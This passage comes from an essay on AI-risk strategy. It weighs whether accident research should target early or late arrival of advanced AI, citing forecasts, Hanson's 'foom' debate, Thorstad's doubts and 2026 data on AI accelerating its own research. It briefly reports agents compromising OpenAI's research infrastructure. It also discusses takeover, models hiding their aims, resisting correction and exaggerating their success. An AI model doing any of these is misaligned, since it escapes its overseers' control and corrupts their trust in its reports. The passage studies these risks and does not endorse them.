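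Forecasts have changed a lot since 2015. Suppose, for illustration, that someone in 2026 puts a 60% chance on AI arriving in the next 20 years and a 30% chance on the 50 years after that. The probability ratio is then 2 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, both models now favour work on early AI. The first gives 2 × 1.5 × 10 = 30, and the second gives 2 × 3 = 6.

The other medians are probably out of date too. Much of the safety research since 2015 has used systems that exist now, so past work may no longer lean three to one towards late scenarios. If it leans two to one towards early ones, the second model gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, a tie.

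Twenty years may also be the wrong place to divide early from late. Cotton-Barratt put the line where he thought different strategies would start to make sense, and invited readers to move it. For someone choosing between a quick project and founding a research institute, five years is probably a better line. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which makes the ratio 0.25, almost the same as the 0.22 in 2015. The choice is much the same as it was then, except that "late" now starts after five years instead of twenty.

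### Is the future worth more if AI comes later?

In Cotton-Barratt's models, averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it would happen. But in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how well the future goes afterward, which may depend on when AI arrives.

Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates by which AI might do all of the research needed to improve AI:

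- **2027:** A leading American company probably gets there first, progress is then very fast, and governments have had little time to prepare.
- **2035:** China might be ahead, other companies may have replaced the current leaders, and people have had years to get used to AI.
- **2045:** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

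One way to improve the long-term future is to lower the risk of an AI takeover. The value of doing so is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Another way is to make improvements that matter only if there is no takeover, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Their value is how much better they would make that future multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

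For example, suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding a takeover, and that a future without one would be worth 40 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100. Lowering the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would add 0.4 to the expected value of the future, while raising the value of a future without a takeover from 40 to 41 would add 0.7.

Taylor and MacAskill's conclusions about AI takeover are the ones relevant to accident research, because a takeover that nobody intended would be an accident, whereas a coup that people carry out with AI would be misuse.

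To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, they each guessed the chance of clearing four hurdles. Each guess assumes that humanity has avoided a takeover and cleared the hurdles above it in the table. Taylor's figure comes first.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
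| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

In both columns of guesses, 2035 comes out best. Compared with 2027, the future is worth 1.29 times as much for Taylor and 1.54 times as much for MacAskill. Compared with 2045, it is worth 1.93 and 1.58 times as much. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16 instead of 0.14, which would reduce her 1.93 to about 1.75.)

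Suppose someone working on takeover risk could lower it by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. By these ratios, focusing on the 2027 scenario would have higher leverage only if she could lower the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's numbers, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. She would still have to account for how likely each date is.

The 2027 future scores lower mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 future mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's are likely to have more influence. Taylor estimates about a 50% chance that China becomes dominant in the 2045 scenario and, if it does, about a 50% chance that a handful of people would control nearly everything. That adds 25 percentage points of risk, compared with only about 2.5 from American dominance. Someone who disagrees with this judgment about China has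 much less reason to think a late arrival is bad.

Taylor and MacAskill disagree far more about the value of the future than about how it changes with the date. MacAskill thinks it much less likely that people with good enough values will have power, so his totals are about a fifth to a third of hers. They agree that 2035 is best, but this isn't strong evidence because they worked on the question together. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. They initially expected later dates to be better. They consider the general point about the value of the future more important than the numbers.

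### Who should aim at which date?

Taylor and MacAskill's advice depends on what people have to offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately can probably do the most to reduce the risk of AI takeover if AI comes early, because skilled people will be scarce. They advise funders to plan for AI arriving closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. A later date gives new organisations time to grow, and funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of controllable AIs to do research.

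They tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future in other ways plan for dates around 2045. A takeover is less likely if AI comes later, so this work is more likely to matter.

Cotton-Barratt's first model supports the advice to researchers. Taylor and MacAskill note that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many safety researchers, has grown by 10–25% a year. If work on AI accidents grows at that rate, the total will be two to six times as large after eight more years. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of today's research would then do between a half and a sixth as much to reduce the risk in 2035 as in 2027. This drop in effectiveness outweighs the gain from a future that is 1.29 or 1.54 times as valuable. Funders are in a different position because they can invest their money and spend it later.

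Some projects only make sense if smarter-than-human AI arrives at particular times. Recruiting high-school students or supporting politicians running for junior offices does little good if AI comes in 2027. Building a community of safety researchers in China will probably take a long time, but it could matter a great deal if China leads AI development in 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if AI comes soon.

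### Ord's case for planning across the whole range

Ord thinks that many people working on AI risk put too much weight on early dates. In *Broad Timelines*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, he agrees that governments and universities should do much more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks specialists are already hedging strongly against it, and he worries that some are betting on it.

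On Ord's forecast, a five-year project such as his next book keeps about 80% of its value after he allows for the chance that it comes too late. If the project was several times better than his other options, it probably still is. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, allowing for AI arriving first will leave it the best about half the time.

Organisations, research fields and careers in government can take even longer, but they can also grow. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. Ten years ago Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that long projects can succeed, but not how often, because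 Ord chose projects that had worked. Most new organisations don't grow like this.

If smarter-than-human AI came late, the world would also be very different by then. Nine years before Ord's essay, nobody had built a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. By 2035 different companies or countries could be in the lead, and mass unemployment might have made the public much more willing to restrict AI. People worried about AI might also have lost influence because they had warned of changes that hadn't yet come. Ord therefore advises being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on details of today's world, and avoiding statements that would discredit the field if smarter-than-human AI came late.

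In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord uses the example of a town near a volcano. If an eruption might come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because there isn't time for anything better. If the eruption might also be more than ten years away, the town should start building earthworks to divert the lava. Ord wants people to specialise according to their opportunities, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date for AGI.

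He also warns people not to choose a plan just to avoid regret. Someone who spends five years setting up an institution might feel foolish if AI arrives just before it opens, even if founding it was the right decision. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried about the opposite regret. If AI had a 1% chance of arriving early, then in most of the other 99% of cases people would look back and think that an early arrival had never been likely. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste. Both kinds of regret are poor guides because they depend on how things turn out rather than on what people could have known.

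### The reply that most people should still aim early

In a comment, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with Ord that people should consider a wide range of dates. But he thought most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thought people have more leverage if AI comes soon, because fewer others are working on the problem, the situation is riskier, and it's easier to plan for a world much like today's.

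Most importantly for accident research, he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if smarter-than-human AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines usually helps less if it comes early. For example, a monitor for today's coding agents could still teach researchers something in 2045, but a plan to train safety researchers over 15 years does very little if smarter-than-human AI arrives in three.

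One reader doubted that acting on short timelines does so little harm if smarter-than-human AI arrives late. The reader argued that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of its early arrival to justify working at the frontier, and then advance it. This is a serious objection to building more powerful AI in the name of safety, but it applies much less to accident research that doesn't make AI more capable.

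Another reader thought the specialists weren't hedging well against early AI either, because they do too much work on alignment and too little on slowing AI down. If smarter-than-human AI arrives early, researchers may not have time to solve alignment, so delaying AI could be more valuable than starting another research project.

In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin (2026) of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses Greenblatt's arguments to work out how a person should weigh different periods. He asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some will come before AI reaches any particular level and others after. Greenblatt endorsed rough numbers for this in a conversation with Levin, who then gave work three times as much leverage before 2029 as from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much after 2036.

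| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin's example is someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that. Counting only the importance of the decisions in the years up to 2036, the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 and starting work immediately scores 60. With leverage included, the degree scores about 60 and starting immediately scores 87.

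Levin says his leverage figures may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving. But starting immediately is better as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, which is far less than a factor of three. The result depends more on the assumption that the degree would make her 40% more effective. If it doubled her effectiveness, the two options would almost tie, at 86 to 87, even with Levin's leverage figures. That fits Ord's advice that exceptional opportunities can be worth a long wait.

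Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives two more reasons to prepare for smarter-than-human AI arriving early. First, most of the danger may lie in early scenarios even if they are unlikely. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does but only a 5% chance if it arrives later. Early AI then contributes 5 percentage points of risk, and later AI contributes 4. Second, people can usually move from short-term work to long-term work if AI turns out to be late, but they can't go back and do urgent work that they skipped.

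The option to switch later is a good reason for most researchers to do urgent work first, but not for everyone to do so, because a field that takes 15 years to build won't exist in 2041 unless somebody starts now.

Greenblatt seems right about most accident research, and Ord seems right that a minority should take longer-term bets. Ord also thinks that people who can achieve something now should carry on, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Their remaining disagreement is partly about probabilities. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of automating its own research within five years should cut the value of a five-year project by more than Ord's 20%. But even halving a project's value doesn't rule it out if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

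### Which research would last?

Suppose that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2050 and isn't a language model. A piece of accident research from 2026 will have been worth doing only if it still applies to the new design and other people haven't made it redundant in the intervening 24 years.

*Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk...* concludes that more research would still be useful if the design of AI changed than one might expect. Tests that look only at what a system does should work on almost any AI, and researchers could keep the software that runs them. Much of the work on controlling an AI that may not be trustworthy should also carry over. One commenter on the post points out that a lot of this work assumes only that the AI is a computer program.

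However, a test that still runs may no longer measure the same thing. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about how a different kind of AI behaves. Researchers would need to check again what the results mean, so the method is likely to outlast the findings. The same is true when researchers train a model to misbehave in order to study it. They could repeat the experiment on a new kind of AI, and already having a good experimental question would save them time even if the answer changed.

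Interpretability methods are less certain to transfer. The post argues that methods for breaking a network into parts, only a few of which are active at a time, could transfer because no general AI needs all of its knowledge for any one task. That hope is reasonable, but these methods have already proved unreliable on language models, so it would be unwise to count on them for even less familiar systems.

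Methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning would probably become obsolete first, because a new kind of AI might not write its reasoning down. Some language models are already doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. This research may still be well worth doing for its benefits over the next few years, but the chance that it will help in 2050 is not a good reason to do it.

Mathematical theory about AI in general could last longest, since a proven theorem stays true. But it might be useless if it describes an idealised system that nobody builds, as MIRI's experience suggests. Levin argues that research aimed only at AI that arrives late has low leverage, because many more people will work on the problem later, and that researchers have to guess what that AI will be like. Theory is a better bet when it requires many sequential steps and doesn't depend on guesses about how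 AI will be designed.

Research on language models might also matter indirectly. If smarter-than-human AI is decades away, people will probably use language models to help design whatever replaces them. A model that exaggerates its success on tasks people can't easily check could introduce flaws into its successor. Research that makes language models honest about such tasks would be valuable even if no language model became dangerous.

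David Manheim, commenting on Nesov's argument about unfinished research, pointed out that superintelligence might still be a long way off even if an early form of AGI comes soon. He added that aligning the weaker systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problems of the stronger ones. If there is a long gap between early AGI and superintelligence, researchers could have years of help from AI in the meantime, and unfinished theory would have more time to become useful.

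Research that still applies after AI designs change matters less if someone else would have done it anyway. A good set of tests from 2026 might still run in 2050, but by then other people would surely have written better ones. Its lasting contribution would be any part it played in helping the field grow or keeping the field from going in the wrong direction. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, with the medians for relevance and total work, an extra year of direct research does a fifteenth as much good if AI arrives late as if it arrives early. In the second model, where each year of work attracts more work, it does a third as much.

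The possibility that smarter-than-human AI is decades away should help most researchers choose between similar projects, but it isn't a reason to give up urgent work. If two projects would be equally useful in the event of an early arrival, the better choice is the one that trains more people or whose methods will carry over to other kinds of AI. Someone who was nearly certain that AI was decades away should put most of her effort into training researchers, building institutions and working on theory that takes decades to develop. If AI were more than 70 years away, today's tests would be out of use well before it arrived, and those institutions would have to survive for generations to make any difference.

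## Does the case depend on AI rapidly improving itself?

In 2017 the economist Robin Hanson challenged the case for starting early. He had searched for reasons for society to worry about AI risk now, and concluded that the main one was still runaway self-improvement, or "foom". If foom was unlikely, most of the work could wait. His challenge applies even to someone who expects smarter-than-human AI within five years, because AI that improves gradually might give people time to notice and correct their mistakes.

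Hanson uses "foom" to mean that one AI system with a small team finds a big improvement to its own design, uses it to find more, and within hours or months becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including every other AI. This is narrower than a feedback loop in AI research. If AI sped up research equally at every company, that wouldn't be foom in his sense, however fast it went.

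This matters because the ways people control powerful organisations today would fail against a system stronger than everyone else combined. Companies and governments are much stronger than any individual, but law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. Hanson expects these protections to keep working if there are many AI systems of similar strength. He also expects developers to do most of the work of controlling their own systems, since they lose money when control fails.

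### Hanson's reasons for waiting

Hanson gave his reasons in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people will know more about AI later and that resources saved now can pay for more work then, so starting early needs a special reason. He also argued that most problems appear on a small scale first. Car crashes, for example, are frequent and fairly small, so engineers can learn from them. He was sceptical that AI would cause big problems with no concrete signs until it was too late.

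He also thinks useful safety work needs a real design. Engineers planning a nuclear power station ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and then change the plans. They couldn't do this with only an abstract idea of a power station. He considers building a research field too early just as pointless, like asking people in the year 1000 to found a discipline for studying nuclear war. It might even do harm. Enthusiasts have said for decades that it is time to colonise space, so people may not listen when it is.

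The case for studying AI accidents now is stronger if AI progresses in a few big jumps than if it progresses in many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it will come from a single discovery that could happen at any time, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify doing something now. If it will come from thousands of small improvements, it might arrive 10% sooner or later than expected, but it almost certainly won't arrive next year. Hanson thought the evidence favoured small steps. The most-cited papers in every academic field get only a small share of all citations, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly.

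Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and most of his reasons for waiting get weaker as it gets closer. Safety researchers in 2026 have real systems to study, so his own rule now favours working on them. In 2019 he thought it was fine to work on existing problems, such as deepfakes. His advice to wait still applies to systems whose design nobody knows yet.

Even if AI improves in small steps, those steps could come quickly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2023 restatement of his position, quotes his forecast that the world economy will probably go through a transition in the next few centuries, most likely caused by AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Hanson thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with alignment. But a ten-year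 research programme that began with the transition would finish only as the transition ended, and people might take several years to realise that it had begun.

In the same post, Hanson wrote that people in the year 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. The reply accepts that control is complicated in both cases, but points out that nobody in 1500 expected those weapons within a decade or two, or thought that humanity would go extinct if the first attempt to control them failed. The comparison is fair only if AI is as far away as Hanson thinks.

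Hanson then objected in the comments that his critics kept describing an AI that was already superintelligent, when its later intelligence couldn't explain why its owners hadn't noticed its early growth. A programmer answered that companies had no good measure of dangerous capabilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run. Hanson replied that companies track their revenue closely and would soon notice if customers were unhappy. The programmer didn't expect a hostile superintelligence to upset customers before its takeover succeeded.

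Events in 2026 partly support Hanson. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. At least one developer, then, was measuring a dangerous capability and acted on the result. OpenAI had also paused some training in July, but only after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### Dai's four reasons

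Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, answered Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in 2017 and published in 2019. "Disjunctive" means the case for urgency holds if any one of the reasons is right.

Dai doubts that property rights will survive if AI systems become far more capable than people. If they don't, an intelligence explosion spread across the whole world could be about as bad for humanity as one inside a single company. Dai is replying to Hanson's trust in existing institutions, but the argument is about how much is at stake, so someone could accept it and still think the study of AI accidents should wait.

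Dai's point about cost is more about timing. Dai expected that having to give an AI the right values, and keep them from drifting, would make it much more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs aren't aligned, aligned ones may never catch up with them in the market, so researchers need an affordable method before those first systems spread. But the cost may be lower than Dai expected. Training on human preferences made chatbots more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for it. One commenter argued that companies will always want some control, because nobody can use a completely uncontrollable AI, but that full alignment with human values is probably much harder.

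Dai also expects AI to control a growing share of the economy. This could seem slow to the AIs but fast to people, who might be left with a tiny share before they had solved alignment, even if property rights held. Under Hanson's own forecast, it could happen quickly. If the part of the economy that AIs control starts at 1% and doubles every three months, while the rest doubles every fifteen years, AIs will control half of the economy in about 20 months. Hanson thinks people as a whole would do fine in such an economy, because each AI-run venture would be only a small part of it. That would be true if people owned and kept control of the ventures, but Dai doubts they would.

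Finally, Dai worried about persuasion. By the time human-level AI exists and everyone can see that alignment is difficult, superintelligent AI may be close. It could change what people believe and value through propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Dai didn't know how he could protect his own mind without an equally capable AI on his side. This reason depends more on self-improvement than the others do, because it assumes a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

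If the four reasons were independent and each had a 20% chance of being right, there would be a 59% chance that at least one was right. With the same odds, the real chance is lower, because all four assume AI far more capable than people and would fail together if that were wrong. But none of them requires one small team to overtake the world, so Hanson was wrong to treat that scenario, known as foom, as the only serious reason for urgency.

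### Can money saved now buy research later?

In the comments on Dai's post, Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they spend. If there will be signs of trouble, he argued, it makes sense to save resources for a big effort when those signs appear.

Several commenters doubted this. One pointed out that a thousand times more resources hadn't made various sciences a thousand times faster. Another compared alignment to general relativity, saying that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have discovered it fifty times as fast. But if alignment needs only one breakthrough that a small team could make, every additional team has its own chance of finding it, so a late effort with many teams could work well.

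Dai thought Hanson's advice made little sense for researchers, since not working today doesn't create more researchers later. A funder could save money, but the savings would join a much larger pool once the warning signs were clear, and would be hard to spend because of the shortage of qualified people. This argument was good in 2019 but is weaker now that AI agents can do some alignment research for a few dollars an hour. A funder may be able to buy research later without finding more people to do it, though it would still need people who could tell good research from bad.

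Dai also had a reason to start even if AGI was a century or more away. He thought that the safest approaches to alignment required answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take that long to find. He called starting after a clear ten-year warning "pretty hopeless". Hanson doubted that solving these problems would help much, and expected researchers to do useful work once they could see what the systems were like. Dai asked why philosophy couldn't complement that work. His argument is plausible if AI needs precise answers to questions that philosophers haven't settled in thousands of years. It is less convincing if people can keep AI under their control while they continue to disagree, because then nobody has to answer the questions first.

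They disagreed most sharply about dates. Dai quoted Paul Christiano, who estimated a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a steady rate for at least a century, and that only an unprecedented foom-like jump would change this so soon.

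Hanson will probably win a bet on the ten-year prediction, since human labour is far from obsolete and the period ends around 2029. But Christiano also thought Hanson would probably win, because he gave the prediction only a 15% chance, so the result won't show who was right about safety research. A better way to judge that is to ask, as Dai did, how high these probabilities would have to be before substantial work on alignment became worthwhile.

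Another comment explains why foom could matter a lot even if it isn't likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of foom, and without foom, warning signs will bring in ten times as much funding. People who already care about the problem should then focus on preparing for foom, because later funders can deal with the gradual scenario. Hanson might accept this reasoning but disagree with the 50% estimate.

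### Thorstad's five doubts

Hanson's challenge assumed that runaway self-improvement was unlikely. The most detailed case for that assumption is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024). The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI will become smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be far too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

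Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that anything like this will happen:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often slows down. A famous model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and later projections had the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.
2. Good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
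3. A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If a company makes nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be strange to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement.

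Thorstad thinks these reasons leave runaway growth possible but put the burden of proof on its advocates, who haven't met it. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in the results, since Turing helped to create the computer and an average person wouldn't have. Thorstad replies that one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, doesn't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

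### Can the loop outrun harder problems?

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but AI that does research also adds to the supply of researchers. Whether AI rapidly improves itself depends on whether that supply grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Suppose AI does all the research needed to improve AI, the number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research done per month. The first doubling takes a year. The outcome then depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last:

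| | Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | Each doubling needs 3 times as much research as the last |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third doubling | 6.75 months | 27 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Just under 4 years in total | About 113 years in total |

Progress gets faster if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and slower if it needs more. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so we can't infer from this alone which will happen.

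Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows how much the size of the effect matters. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold. But capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger. Better ideas about chips don't help until someone has built a factory, and having cleverer designers isn't enough to build one a thousand times faster.

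Researchers can improve software without waiting for a factory, so the loop is more likely to work in software. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson discuss this in a reply to critics such as Thorstad, which Kirk-Giannini introduced in *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also offer a mathematical model and evidence that strong growth is plausible in machine learning, but the evidence is very uncertain. After a reader corrected an error, the 90% interval for one of their estimates implies that each doubling needs about 1.3 to 2.3 times as much research as the last, so the loop could either speed up or slow down.

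The same reader questioned their assumption that research effort grows in proportion to the computing power available to run AI researchers. Kirk-Giannini imagined copying Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. He thought the copies would be at least as useful as the same number of new recruits, since a company has to accept less talented people as it hires more. The reader thought that a few copies would help, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The reader argued that science progresses through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people.

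This objection seems right about very large numbers of copies, and if so, the loop would be weaker than the table suggests. How much weaker is unclear, because developers could train AI researchers differently or have them take different approaches.

Thorstad also argues against a more extreme claim than accident research needs to assume. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly change what AI can do within a short time in ways that matter for safety. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, accelerating early and then leveling off. But a plateau is reassuring only if it comes early enough. If AI made ten years of progress in one year and then stalled for a century, Thorstad would be right about the long run, but safety researchers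 would still have had nine fewer years to prepare.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026, companies had begun measuring how much AI contributed to its own development. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate had doubled on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that it rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

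The amount of agent work grew even faster, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. But as TechRadar notes, more activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster. OpenAI expects the research steps that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit.

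Choosing what to work on could be one of those bottlenecks. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning. People still supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's two latest models, but pre-training researchers said they had developed some of them with the company's Codex agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

According to the Russian report, OpenAI's staff think they are still better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They aren't impartial about this, though, and one of them doubted the advantage would last.

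The most striking evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which strongly influenced the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

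Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they are right, that is a surprisingly large boost for a company that is progressing only about twice as fast. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks could explain it. If AI made about half of the company's work 12 times faster and didn't help with the rest, overall progress would be 1.9 times as fast. Making AI infinitely fast at that half would then raise the total only to about 2.1. For progress to speed up much more, AI would have to take over more of the other half. (The employees could also be overestimating, as people often do when they rate their own productivity.)

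Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details might help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also found that Anthropic's public report from August had understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

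OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. OpenAI found that frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That rate is only about 17% higher than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks benchmarks are misleading because they favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work, and are improving more slowly, than influential forecasts projected. This is a fair criticism of using benchmark trends to predict when superintelligence will arrive, and it also applies to METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks. But agents still improved on OpenAI's real research tasks, more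 than doubling their success rate on the longer ones in seven months.

### Is this already a loop?

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway loop. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research in 2026 but never increase it further. Each later advance would take half as long, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. In a runaway loop, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research even more.

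*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts AI as improving itself only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making further improvements. Greater use of AI in research doesn't prove that this is happening. The loop could run through a whole company of people, agents, automated tests and computers, without any single AI rewriting its own code. In the strongest version, AI generates, tests and carries out most of the improvements with little human direction.

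By this standard, there is some feedback at Anthropic, since METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time. But one year of faster progress is too little to establish whether each new round will arrive sooner than the last. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the pace surprised even a well-informed forecaster.

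Evidence from 2026 makes an industry-wide self-improvement loop look much more likely than it did in 2017, but it doesn't do the same for Hanson's foom, in which a small team overtakes everyone else. The companies nearest to automating AI research are very large and only months apart. But a short lead could matter more if progress keeps accelerating, because three months at twice the old speed equals six months of ordinary progress.

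### If the loop never closes

Suppose Thorstad is right and AI never improves itself at a runaway pace. The premises behind early accident research would fare very differently:

| Premise | Without runaway self-improvement |
|---|---|
| The objectives that developers give AI won't exactly match what they want | Unchanged |
| A capable system with the wrong objective has reasons to resist correction | Unchanged |
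| AI can become much more capable than people | Survives, but it probably takes longer |
| One AI system could overpower everyone else | Much weaker, since rivals and governments have time to respond |
| There will be little warning | Weaker, though forecasts can still be badly wrong |
| Developers have only one chance to get alignment right | Much weaker, unless systems hide their aims until they are powerful |
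| Research has to start before anyone has seen the dangerous systems | Weaker for most research, but not for work that takes decades |
| Research on today's AI will help with later systems | Stronger if the design of AI changes gradually, weaker if the delay brings a completely new design |

Thorstad agrees that arguments about catastrophic risk that don't rely on runaway growth are worth looking for, but he thinks anyone making them must explain how AI without extraordinary powers could defeat humanity, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not destroy it. If the danger is far off, they must also explain why people should act today. Safety methods for the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades would have been of little use for deep learning, and later generations will be richer and better informed.

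His point about urgency combines slow growth with a late arrival, but either could happen without the other. AI could reach human level in 2029 through ordinary investment and then improve steadily. Developers would have more time to learn from failures than if AI were rapidly improving itself, but a five-year safety project started in 2026 would still finish two years after the first human-level systems arrived.

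## What accidents can happen without rapid self-improvement?

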